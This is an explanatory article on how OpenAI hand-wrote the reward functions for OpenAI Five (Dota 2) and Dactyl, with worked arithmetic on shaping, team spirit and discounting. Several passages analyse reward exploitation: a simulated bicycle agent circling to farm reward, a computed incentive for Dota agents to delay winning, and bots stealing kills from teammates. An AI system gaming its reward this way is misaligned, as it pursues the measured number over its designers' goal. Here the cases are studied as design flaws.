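# Hand-written reward functions in OpenAI Five and Dactyl

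## Reward functions, discounting and reward shaping

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, and a rule called the reward function gives it a number after each step. Training adjusts the agent to make the sum of these numbers as large as possible. Engineers at OpenAI wrote the reward functions themselves for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and Dactyl, which controlled a robot hand. They chose which events to count and how much each was worth.

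Training raises the reward whether or not the reward function matches what its designers wanted. This is one reason some researchers prefer to learn the reward function from human judgements instead of writing it by hand. The strength of that reason depends on how much trouble hand-written rewards cause in practice. OpenAI Five and Dactyl are useful cases to examine because OpenAI documented their reward functions in unusual detail.

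### The two tasks

Dota 2 sets two teams of five players against each other. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy's base. Heroes collect gold and experience, which make them stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives a total of about 20,000 steps per game, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. At each step a hero had, on average, between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, depending on the hero. OpenAI simplified the game somewhat, supporting 17 of its 117 heroes.

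The first public success was in one-against-one matches, a smaller version of the game. On 11 August 2017 a bot beat the professional player Dendi on stage at The International, the game's annual championship (OpenAI, *Dota 2*, 2017). OpenAI (2018) announced the five-hero system on 25 June 2018, when the system was beating amateur teams. That August it lost both its games against professionals at The International. The final training run began on 30 June 2018, and the resulting system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none on 13 April 2019.

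*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes Dactyl, which controlled a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to a requested orientation without dropping it. Once the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, a new target appeared. The controlling network learned entirely in simulation and issued a command every 80 milliseconds. An attempt in simulation ended if the hand dropped the block, went 8 seconds (100 commands) without reaching the current target, or reached 50 targets in a row, so feedback on success or failure always came soon. In October 2019 OpenAI presented a successor that solved a Rubik's cube with the same kind of hand.

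### Policy, return and advantage

The standard setting for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Neither task fits this definition perfectly, because Dota 2 hides much of the map from each team and the hand's sensors are noisy, but the same terms still apply.

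A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each available action. In both systems the policy was a neural network with some memory of earlier observations. The return from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, each shrunk according to its delay:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here γ is the discount factor, usually just below 1. In one 2018 run, OpenAI started with γ = 0.998, which halves a reward's weight for every 46 seconds of play before it arrives. OpenAI raised γ as training went on, which made distant rewards count for more.

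The value function V(s) is the return that a policy can expect from state s. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a there. The difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a game like Dota 2. Instead a network learns to predict V, and the training algorithm estimates advantages by comparing its predictions with events. Over a single step the comparison is

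δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which is positive when the reward and the new prediction together beat the old prediction. Both projects combined these differences over many steps, giving less weight to later ones.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind both systems, uses advantages to decide which actions to make more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop in which the current policy acts for a while, the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action taken, and several rounds of gradient ascent make the better-than-average actions more probable and the others less so. Changing a policy too much on one batch of experience can ruin it, so PPO tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. This limit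 is called clipping. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that random play gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version with no limit averaged −0.39.

Nothing in that loop is specific to Dota 2 or to blocks. Andrychowicz and colleagues used OpenAI Five's implementation of PPO for Dactyl without modification. The two projects used different simulators and networks, and in each the reward function defined success.

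### Self-play and TrueSkill

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, starting from random network weights, rather than by imitating human games. In 80% of its training games the latest policy played against itself, and in the other 20% it played earlier versions. Playing earlier versions guarded against what Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its most recent self but forgets how to play against other opponents. Self-play also provides opponents of suitable strength from the start. OpenAI reports that in the first games, the heroes on both sides wandered around the map.

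An agent that mostly plays itself wins about half its games however good it becomes, so the team needed another measure of progress. They used TrueSkill, a rating system that infers skill from match results, and set random play at zero. Each new version played against a pool of 83 reference agents whose ratings the team had already worked out. The strongest of these was the version that beat OG, rated 254. A hand-written bot that could defeat beginners, but not amateurs, was rated about 105. A gap of roughly 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of the time. The ratings slightly overstate the skill of later agents, because every match used the newest version of the game, which older agents had never trained on.

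### Credit assignment

The obvious reward for Dota 2 is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This reward is sparse, meaning it depends only on the final outcome, and it matches the goal exactly. But the learning algorithm then has to solve the credit assignment problem, which means determining which of the roughly 20,000 decisions made by each of five heroes led to the win or loss.

Discounting causes part of the difficulty. At γ = 0.998, a win 20,000 steps away has a weight of 0.998^20,000, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, at the start of the game, so the opening moves have practically no connection with winning. Moving γ closer to 1 restores the connection, but noise still makes small effects hard to detect. If a choice in the first minute raised the chance of winning from 50% to 50.1%, it would take about two million games with the choice and two million without it for the difference in win rates to reach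 twice its standard error. In June 2018 OpenAI Five was playing 180 years' worth of games a day, or about 2.1 million games at 45 minutes each, so evaluating that one choice would have taken the whole system nearly two days.

Learning algorithms do better than raw counting because the value network can detect an improvement in a team's position long before the game ends. But the network has to learn which positions are good, and under a sparse reward it can learn this only from final results. The machines running OpenAI Five's games sent their experience in segments of 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, so most segments contained no result. Information about who won had to pass back from the last segment of each game to earlier ones through the network's own predictions.

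Berner and colleagues say they used a shaped reward, one with added signals for intermediate progress, to make credit assignment easier. It rewarded winning as well as things that human players regard as good, such as gaining gold and destroying towers. A hero that earns gold is rewarded at once, so the algorithm has to assign credit among only a few recent actions.

### The bicycle that went in circles

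Added rewards can also change which behaviour is best. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward for half of each lap without being penalised for the rest.

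In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. Going straight to the goal from the first position therefore gives −3 + 100 = 97. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back then gives a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely, so without discounting its total reward has no limit.

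Discounting limits how much an agent can gain by collecting a bonus repeatedly, but that limit can still exceed the return from reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, shuttling forever between the first two positions is worth about 51, and riding straight to the goal is worth about 103. At γ = 0.998, with the same bonus, shuttling is worth about 251 and riding to the goal about 105. Raising γ can therefore allow a previously harmless flaw in the reward function to dominate.

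The repair is to take back on the way out what the agent gained on the way in, by charging 3 for each step backwards:

| Extra reward | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back | Straight ride to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| +3 forward | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| +3 forward, −3 back | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

The penalty exactly cancels any bonus the agent earns by going around a loop, but each step towards the goal still brings an immediate reward.

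### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add to its ordinary reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. Ng and colleagues proved that a reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks.

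Adding up the extra rewards along a path shows why. For a path through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounted back to the start, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle of the path occurs twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. If the path goes on for ever and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to nothing. If the path ends, giving the final state a potential of zero removes the term. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. (The bicycle's goal has a potential of 9 and not zero, but with γ = 1 one can subtract 9 from every potential without altering any reward.)

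Klassen gives the more formal version, using the equations that relate each state's value to the values of its successors. With shaping, V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. The two potentials cancel in the advantage, Q − V, so it does not change.

A good potential speeds up learning. If Φ(s) equaled the true value of each state under the best policy, every shaped value would be zero, and the agent could judge a move by its immediate shaped reward alone. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the shaping reward produces the same updates as starting the agent with Q estimates built from the potential. The potential is thus the designer's first guess at these values, which the agent can correct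 through experience.

The potential can be a rough estimate. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent had to cross a grid and received a reward of -1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, which estimated the total reward still to come. In another experiment, the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, and the potential rose with the number already collected. The authors report that potentials like these substantially reduced learning time.

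The guarantee holds only if the potential depends only on the state and the shaping term uses the same γ as the return. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach an end state, and that state's potential must be zero. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) describe the result as applying to a single agent in a Markov decision process, a setting that does not include ten heroes who are all learning. The theorem also covers only which policy is best, so shaping can still change which policy an algorithm finds in the time available.

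According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), any added reward that lacks the potential-based form may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task. Whether such a reward does damage depends on the task, and the designer has to find out by analysis or experiment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

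*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Berner and colleagues modelled OpenAI Five's reward "loosely" on potential-based shaping and state that the guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero earned reward for each unit of gold it gained and kept that reward after spending or losing the gold. Under a potential based on the gold it held, the hero would have lost that reward.

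## The OpenAI Five reward function, term by term

Gaining gold is one of 21 events that raised or lowered OpenAI Five's reward. Berner and colleagues list each event in an appendix, with its weight and who receives the reward. Ten are labeled "Solo", and the reward goes only to the hero responsible. The other eleven are labeled "Team", and every hero on the team receives the full amount. A win has a weight of 5, so the team's five heroes receive 25 in total.

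| Event | Weight | Goes to | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 5 | Team | Winning the game |
| Ancient health | 5 | Team | Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction of its maximum |
| Barracks | 6 | Team | Damaging and destroying a barracks |
| Mega creeps | 4 | Team | Unlocking the strongest creeps |
| Tier 1 tower | 2.25 | Team | Damaging and destroying an outermost tower |
| Tier 2 tower | 3 | Team | The same, for the next tower in |
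| Tier 3 tower | 4.5 | Team | The same, for a tower at the edge of the base |
| Tier 4 tower | 2.25 | Team | The same, for a tower beside the ancient |
| Shrine | 2.25 | Team | The same, for a building that heals heroes |
| Aegis | 5 | Team | Picking up an item that brings a dead hero back to life |
| Courier death | −2 | Team | Losing the unit that delivers items |
| Gold gained | 0.006 | Solo | Each unit of gold |
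| Gold spent | 0.0006 | Solo | Each unit spent on items without using the courier |
| Experience | 0.002 | Solo | Each experience point |
| Health | 2 | Solo | Change in the hero's health, on a curve |
| Mana | 0.75 | Solo | Change in the hero's mana, as a fraction of its maximum |
| Hero death | −1 | Solo | Dying |
| Hero kill | −0.6 | Solo | Killing an enemy hero |
| Last hit | −0.16 | Solo | Striking the blow that kills a creep |
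| Deny | 0.15 | Solo | Killing a creep on one's own side |
| Wrong lane | −0.15 | Solo | Each second outside an assigned part of the map |

In its June 2018 announcement, OpenAI said the reward consisted mostly of statistics that human players use to judge how they are doing: net worth, kills, deaths, assists and last hits. The published list has no entry for assists, but a hero that helps with a kill can still get a share of the experience and gold.

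Three adjustments turn these raw scores into the reward used for training. One shrinks most rewards as the game goes on, and another subtracts the enemy team's average. The third, team spirit, blends each hero's reward with its own team's average. In the arithmetic below, team spirit is 0, so there is no blending.

### Gold, experience and the negative weights

Heroes earn much of their gold from creeps, small computer-controlled fighters that walk in waves from each base towards the enemy's along three paths called lanes. According to *Dote Night*, Rock Paper Shotgun's glossary for beginners, a hero gains experience just by being nearby when an enemy creep dies, but only the hero that lands the killing blow gets the gold. Players call this a last hit, and timing it is one of the game's basic skills.

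The weights for a last hit (−0.16) and a hero kill (−0.6) are negative, which offsets part of the reward for the gold and experience that these events bring in. Without the negative weights, the function would count both events very heavily. Lowering the weights on gold and experience instead would also have cut the reward for gold from every other source.

Berner and colleagues put the total reward for a last hit, after the correction, at about 0.4, but it appears to be lower when calculated from the game's own figures. In patch 7.20, which Valve, the game's developer, released while OpenAI Five was in training, a hero that denied a creep received a fifth of its gold. Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update* lists that fifth as 7 to 8 gold for a melee creep and 9 to 11 for a ranged one, so the full amounts were about 35 to 40 and 45 to 55. Dota 2 Wiki's *Experience points* lists 57 and 69 experience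 points for the same creeps in a later version. With these amounts, a melee creep is worth about 0.34 before the correction and 0.18 after it, and a ranged creep about 0.44 and 0.28. The published 0.4 is closer to the uncorrected values. It may date from an older version of the game, since the team chose what to reward at the start of the project and Valve kept changing the creeps.

A fixed deduction can also turn a small gain into a loss. The kobold, one of the weakest neutral creeps on the wiki's list, gives 14 experience points, which add 0.028 to the reward. If the deduction applied to neutral creeps too, killing a kobold would reduce the reward unless it gave at least 22 gold.

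The function directly gives a hero 0.15 for denying, which means killing one of its own side's nearly dead creeps so that the enemy gets no gold and less experience from it. Most of the benefit to the hero is what its opponents fail to earn, which its own gold and experience do not reflect.

The small reward for spending gold applied only to items bought without the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to a hero, so it gave heroes a reason to visit a shop in person. It could not teach the agent what to buy, because a hand-written script decided which items heroes bought and in what order. A hero received a reward of 6 for earning 1,000 gold and another 0.6 for spending it at a shop.

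### Health and mana

A hero with 10% of its health left is in much more danger than one at 60%, so losing another tenth matters more to it. The reward function reflects this with a curve. If x is the hero's health as a fraction of its maximum, the curve is

h(x) = (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2,

and the hero receives 2 times any change in h.

| Health | h(x) | 2 × h(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 2 |
| Half | 0.719 | 1.44 |
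| 10% | 0.222 | 0.44 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 |

Falling from full health to half reduces the reward by 0.56, and falling from half to 10% reduces it by 0.99, although the second drop is smaller. The slope of the curve is (1 + 4(1 − x)³)/2, which is 0.5 at full health and 2.5 at the point of death, so a small change in health affects the reward five times as much near death as at full health. Healing a badly hurt hero therefore earns more than healing a nearly healthy one by the same amount. The team set this function once and never tuned it.

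Dying subtracts a further 1, so a hero that goes from full health to dead loses 3 in total. Dead heroes return to their base after a delay with their health restored. Berner and colleagues do not say whether a returning hero regains the 2 it lost with its health.

Heroes use mana to cast spells, and the reward for mana is linear, with a weight of 0.75. A spell that uses a fifth of a hero's mana reduces the reward by 0.15 at once, and the hero regains this as its mana refills. Casting spells at nothing therefore brings a small immediate penalty.

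### Buildings, Roshan and the courier

Harsono's *Everything You Need to Know About the Dota 2 Map* describes the defences a team has to break through. Each lane has three towers, numbered from the outermost inwards, and two barracks behind the third. Two tier 4 towers guard the ancient. When a team destroys a barracks, its own creeps of the matching type become stronger in that lane. Destroying all six barracks gives the team mega creeps in every lane, which are stronger still.

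The weights rise as the attackers get closer to the enemy base, from 2.25 for a tier 1 tower to 6 for a barracks. Counting each barracks separately, all the towers and barracks are worth 69.75 to every hero on the attacking team, and the mega creeps add 4. The win and the ancient's health are worth 10 together. Before any adjustment, most of the reward for demolishing the enemy's base therefore comes from the towers, barracks and mega creeps.

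Two-thirds of the reward for a building comes in proportion to the damage it takes, and the last third comes when it falls. For a tier 1 tower, that is 1.5 for the damage and 0.75 for the destruction. Such a tower had 1,800 health in patch 7.20, so 100 points of damage gave every hero on the team 0.083. A team could therefore learn that hitting towers was worthwhile before it had ever destroyed one. It also had a reason to destroy a damaged tower, since leaving it at 10% health would mean missing 0.9 of the total 2.25.

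A team gets the Aegis by killing Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. The Aegis has a weight of 5, the same as winning the game. Early agents were too weak to kill Roshan at full strength, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. They could not learn from the large reward without experiencing it, so OpenAI randomised Roshan's health in training, sometimes making it very easy to kill.

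Losing a courier subtracts 2 from the reward of each of the five heroes, or 10 across the team, whereas a hero's death subtracts 1 plus a penalty for the health the hero lost. A script controlled the courier, so the learned policy could not move it out of danger. The policy could affect this term only by protecting its own courier or hunting the enemy's.

A hero loses 0.15 reward for every second it spends in the wrong lane. Over a minute, the penalty adds up to 9 before adjustment, which is more than the reward for a win. At the start of each training game, OpenAI assigned each hero to some of the lanes at random, and the penalty applied until a randomly chosen time.

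### Subtracting the enemy's average

Dota 2 is a zero-sum game, since one team's win is the other's loss, but the raw scores do not add up to zero. If both teams spend ten minutes killing creeps without fighting each other, all ten heroes collect gold and experience. In self-play the same network controls both sides, so training could push it towards such a truce. OpenAI said the correction was meant to stop the agents from "finding positive-sum situations".

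The correction subtracts the average raw score of the five enemies from each hero's own score:

adjusted score = own score − (sum of the five enemies' scores) / 5.

A team's adjusted scores add up to its raw total minus the other team's raw total, so a team gains only when it outscores its opponents. The other team's adjusted scores add up to the same number with the opposite sign, so all ten sum to zero. If every hero in the truce earns 400 gold a minute, each has a raw score of 2.4 a minute from gold and an adjusted score of 0.

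The subtraction also rewards damage to enemy heroes, which the list doesn't reward directly. An enemy that falls from full health to half loses 0.56, which lowers the enemy average by 0.11. Every hero on the other team then gains 0.11, whether or not it dealt the damage. So even with team spirit at 0, part of each hero's reward depends on what its teammates do.

For the same reason, the subtraction could not have replaced the reward for denying. If a deny stops an enemy from earning 0.18 for a last hit, it raises the denier's adjusted score by only 0.036, about a quarter of the direct reward of 0.15.

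### Game time

Heroes grow much stronger during a game. One that struggles to kill a single creep at the start may kill a whole group with one stroke by the end, so late play produces far more reward, both positive and negative. Berner and colleagues write that without a correction the learning procedure concentrates on the late game and ignores the early game. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

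0.6^(T / 10 minutes),

where T is the time since the game began.

| Minute | Factor | Tier 1 tower | Barracks | Hero death | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 3.6 | −0.6 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 2.16 | −0.36 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.216 | 0.49 | 1.30 | −0.22 | 5 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.78 | −0.13 | 5 |

A barracks starts with a larger weight than a win, but the factor shrinks its reward below the win's within the first four minutes, before any team is likely to reach a barracks. At minute 40, a barracks is worth 6 × 0.13, or about 0.78, while a win is still worth 5. The reward for damaging the ancient also shrinks, from 5 to 0.65.

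Because the game-time factor falls exponentially, it acts as a second discount on every reward except the one for winning. At γ = 0.9997, the value OpenAI reached in its June 2018 run, a reward loses half its weight for every five minutes of delay. For gold, towers and the other intermediate rewards, the game-time factor shortens that half-life to about 3.7 minutes.

### One kill and ten rewards

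Suppose a hero kills an enemy at minute 10, alone and without losing health or using mana. The victim started the fight at full health and had 4,000 experience points. Under patch 7.20, the killers of a hero shared 40 experience points plus 0.14 times the victim's experience, so the lone killer gets 600. The gold depends on several things, including the victim's net worth. According to Valve's notes for patch 7.11, one part of it was 70 plus 2.6% of the victim's net worth, paid only when the killer's team was behind. This example assumes a round 300 gold.

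The killer's raw score is 300 × 0.006 = 1.8 for gold, plus 600 × 0.002 = 1.2 for experience, minus 0.6 for the kill itself, for a total of 2.4. The victim scores −3, losing 1 for dying and 2 for losing its health. A hero usually loses some gold when it dies, but this does not affect the score. The other eight heroes do nothing and score 0. The killer's team therefore averages 0.48 and the victim's team −0.6.

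| Hero | Raw score | After subtracting the enemy average | After the factor for minute 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.80 |
| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Victim | −3.0 | −3.48 | −2.09 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | 0 | −0.48 | −0.29 |
| All ten heroes | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

One team's adjusted scores add up to 3.0 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.4 and the other's to −3.48 − 4 × 0.48 = −5.4, so the total is zero. The corrective weight of −0.6 lowers the killer's adjusted score by a sixth, from 3.6 to 3.0.

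The example also shows why the subtraction matters. If heroes do get their 2 back when they respawn at full health, a kill adds 1.4 to the ten players' raw total. Two heroes who took turns killing each other would then each gain 1.4 for every kill and death together. With the subtraction, each gains exactly what the other loses, and the cycle gives them no net reward if the kills are equally valuable and close together in time.

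### Why the shaping guarantee fails

The shaping theorem requires added rewards to have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a potential that equals zero when the game ends. The reward for winning is the real objective, so the other 20 entries are the added rewards. None of them meets the conditions exactly, though some come much closer than others.

Health and mana come closest, because a hero loses reward as they fall and regains it as they recover. Their potential would be 2h(x) plus 0.75 times the fraction of mana remaining. But the function pays the plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ. That is the same as

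[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′),

which is a proper shaping term plus a small payment at every step for being in a good state. At γ = 0.9997 and before the game-time factor, a hero at full health collects about 0.27 a minute in this way, and a hero at half health about 0.19. The game-time factor causes another small leak. A hero that uses all its mana at minute 10 loses 0.45, and if its mana is full again at minute 11 it gets back only 0.43.

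The wrong-lane penalty is further from the required form. A potential-based term would penalize a hero once for leaving its lane and give back the same amount, apart from discounting, when it returned. OpenAI's term keeps penalizing the hero for as long as it stays away and gives nothing back.

Subtracting the enemy team's average score and applying team spirit both take weighted sums of the heroes' scores. A weighted sum of potential-based terms is also potential-based, so neither step makes the reward any less potential-based. Even if every term were potential-based, the theorem would not apply directly, because all ten heroes are learning.

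The most serious failure involves gold, experience, kills and buildings. One could define a potential for these by adding running totals to the state, such as all the gold a hero has ever earned. Each new piece of gold would then raise the potential, just as it raises the reward. But the potential has to return to zero at the end of the game, so the last step would have to subtract everything these totals had added. A hero that had earned 20,000 gold would receive a penalty of 120, before the game-time factor. OpenAI's function has no such penalty, so a team can gain by delaying a win to collect more reward.

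To see how strong that incentive is, suppose that at minute 40 a team could either destroy the ancient immediately or kill creeps for one more minute first. At γ = 0.9997, waiting a minute reduces the value of the win by about 0.63. Each unit of gold is worth 0.006 × 0.13 by then, so every hero on the team would have to earn about 810 gold more than the average enemy during that minute to make up the difference. Without the game-time factor, 105 more gold per hero would be enough, which is roughly three melee creeps. OpenAI introduced the factor so that agents would learn the early game properly, but it also makes stalling much less attractive.

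Buildings give the team a stronger incentive to delay winning. Suppose the same team has destroyed the barracks in one lane, and the four in the other lanes are still standing but undefended. If the team spends two minutes destroying them before finishing the game, each hero gains about 2.9 after discounting from the barracks and the mega creeps. The delay reduces the reward for the win by about 1.2 and the reward for the ancient's health by 0.2, so each hero ends up with about 1.5 more. An added risk of losing of nearly one in five would cancel that gain. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the loss from the delay and so increases the net gain, as with the bicycle.

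This is a calculation about incentives, and an agent may not find or follow every incentive in its reward function. The agents OpenAI described in June 2018 pressed their advantages to end games quickly.

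## Team spirit and the sharing of reward among five heroes

The calculations so far set team spirit to 0. In training, OpenAI blended each hero's reward with its team's average, and team spirit, written τ (tau), was the weight on the average. If ρ_i is the reward hero i earned and ρ̄ is the mean of what the five heroes earned, the hero's final reward is

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

When team spirit (τ) is 0, each hero receives only the reward it earns. When τ is 1, all five receive the same amount, one-fifth of the team's total. For values in between, a hero keeps 1 − 0.8τ of what it earns, including its own share of the team average, and each of its four teammates receives τ/5. These shares add up to 1, so team spirit moves reward between teammates without changing the total.

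The kill at minute 10 from the previous section shows the effect. The first column repeats the final rewards from that example.

| Hero | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 1.80 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Victim | −2.09 | −1.66 | −0.94 | −0.65 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | −0.29 | −0.40 | −0.58 | −0.65 |

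In this table the sharing comes after the subtraction of the enemy team's average, m, but the order makes no difference. Subtracting first lowers each hero's score and the team's average by m, so the blend is (1 − τ)(ρ_i − m) + τ(ρ̄ − m), which equals (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄ − m. Sharing first gives the same result because sharing doesn't change a team's average, so the amount subtracted is still m.

Team spirit changes the relative value of "Team" and "Solo" events to a single hero. A "Team" event gives all five heroes the same amount, so blending their rewards has no effect. A "Solo" reward shrinks for the hero that earned it as τ rises. For example, destroying a tier 1 tower and collecting 375 gold are both worth 2.25 to a hero at τ = 0. At τ = 1, the tower is still worth 2.25 to that hero, but the gold is worth only 0.45, so a "Team" reward counts five times as much as a "Solo" reward of the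 same size.

Raising τ therefore also weakens a single hero's incentive to delay a win. If its teammates only keep pace with the enemy, a hero at minute 40 must collect about 810 extra gold to make a minute's delay worthwhile at τ = 0, and about 4,000 at τ = 1.

### Noise from teammates

Sharing reward makes credit assignment harder, since a hero can receive reward for something a teammate did. Berner and colleagues warn that the intermediate rewards, which were meant to make credit assignment easier, may then add variance instead. They report that a lower team spirit early in training reduced the variance of the gradient (the random error in each update to the network). This gave heroes clearer feedback while they were learning to fight individually.

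A simple model gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the five heroes' rewards are independent and each has variance σ². The variance of one hero's blended reward is then

[(1 − 0.8τ)² + 4(τ/5)²]σ²,

where the first term comes from the hero's own reward and the second from its teammates'. At τ = 0.3 the two terms are 0.578 and 0.014, so teammates supply about 2% of the variance.

| τ | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's | Variance from teammates | Experience needed |
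|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 2% | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 44% | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 5 |

The last column shows how much experience a hero needs, relative to τ = 0, to detect that one of its actions raises its own earnings by a given amount. The total variance falls as τ rises because averaging smooths out fluctuations, but the effect of the hero's own action on its reward shrinks more than the fluctuations do. OpenAI also divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so a smaller overall scale would not have helped. The ratio of the effect to the fluctuations determines how much experience the hero needs, and at τ = 1 it needs five times as much. Most of that increase comes at higher values of τ, since going from 0 to 0.5 adds only 11%.

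The heroes' real rewards are correlated, because all five receive the "Team" rewards at the same moment and heroes that fight side by side tend to gain or lose together. The value network also predicts some of what teammates will earn, and only the unpredicted part acts as noise. The true penalty for sharing therefore probably differed from the one in the table, but OpenAI did not publish measurements of it.

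### Selfish play at low team spirit

The disadvantage of a low τ is that a hero has little reason to help its teammates. Suppose an action lowers a hero's own reward by 1 and raises one teammate's by b. After sharing, the hero loses 1 − 0.8τ and gains bτ/5, so helping increases its reward only if b exceeds (5 − 4τ)/τ. At τ = 0.3, the teammate would have to gain almost 13 times what the hero gave up. This threshold falls to 2.25 at τ = 0.8 and to 1 at τ = 1, where the hero benefits from helping whenever the team's total reward rises.

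A similar rule applies to taking a kill from a teammate. If a reward of size x will go to one of two teammates, each earns (1 − τ)x more by getting it than by leaving it to the other. In the earlier example, the kill brought 1.8 for gold minus the correction of 0.6, or 1.2 before the game-time factor. A hero that struck the final blow in place of a teammate would therefore gain 1.2 at τ = 0 and nothing at τ = 1.

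Gershgorn (2018) reported in the Quartz article *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* that OpenAI's bots acted selfishly and stole kills from each other when each was rewarded for its own results. Brooke Chan, an engineer on the project, said that with more team spirit "they start caring more about team fighting, and saving one another". In OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, the commentator Blitz, who had played against the system, compared it to "five selfless players".

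Reward was important for teamwork because the heroes had few other ways to coordinate. Each hero had its own copy of the network, and in June 2018 the copies had no explicit communication channel. But they saw almost the same information about the game, so a hero could respond to what its teammates were visibly doing. In the final design, the copies also pooled part of their processed observations.

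Under full sharing (τ = 1), each hero receives the same immediate reward whichever of them collects the gold. The heroes therefore don't have to split it evenly, and any preference about who gets it has to come from what happens later. During training, OpenAI Five began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams commonly do. This is consistent with a rising τ, but Berner and colleagues do not say what caused the change, and the agents were also improving in many other ways.

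### Schedules and the early-training test

OpenAI handled this trade-off by starting with a low τ and raising it. The June 2018 announcement gives a range of 0 to 1 for the system at that time. In the final run, which began at the end of that month, τ rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and a simpler schedule. OpenAI kept τ at 0.3 for the first 13 days, until Rerun's TrueSkill rating reached 210, and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI planned to raise it to 1.0 later but ended the run first because Rerun had already reached its predecessor's skill. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so full sharing was not necessary for play at that level. The comparison does not show that 0.8 is better than 1.0, because Rerun also differed from OpenAI Five in other settings and did not have to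 adapt to a changing game during training.

OpenAI also tested team spirit on its own in small runs of about a week, each with one-eighth of Rerun's batch size (the amount of experience used per update). It counted how many versions of the network each run needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating and compared the counts with those of a baseline at τ = 0.3. Runs with τ = 0 were the fastest to reach ratings below 125, but runs with τ = 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175.

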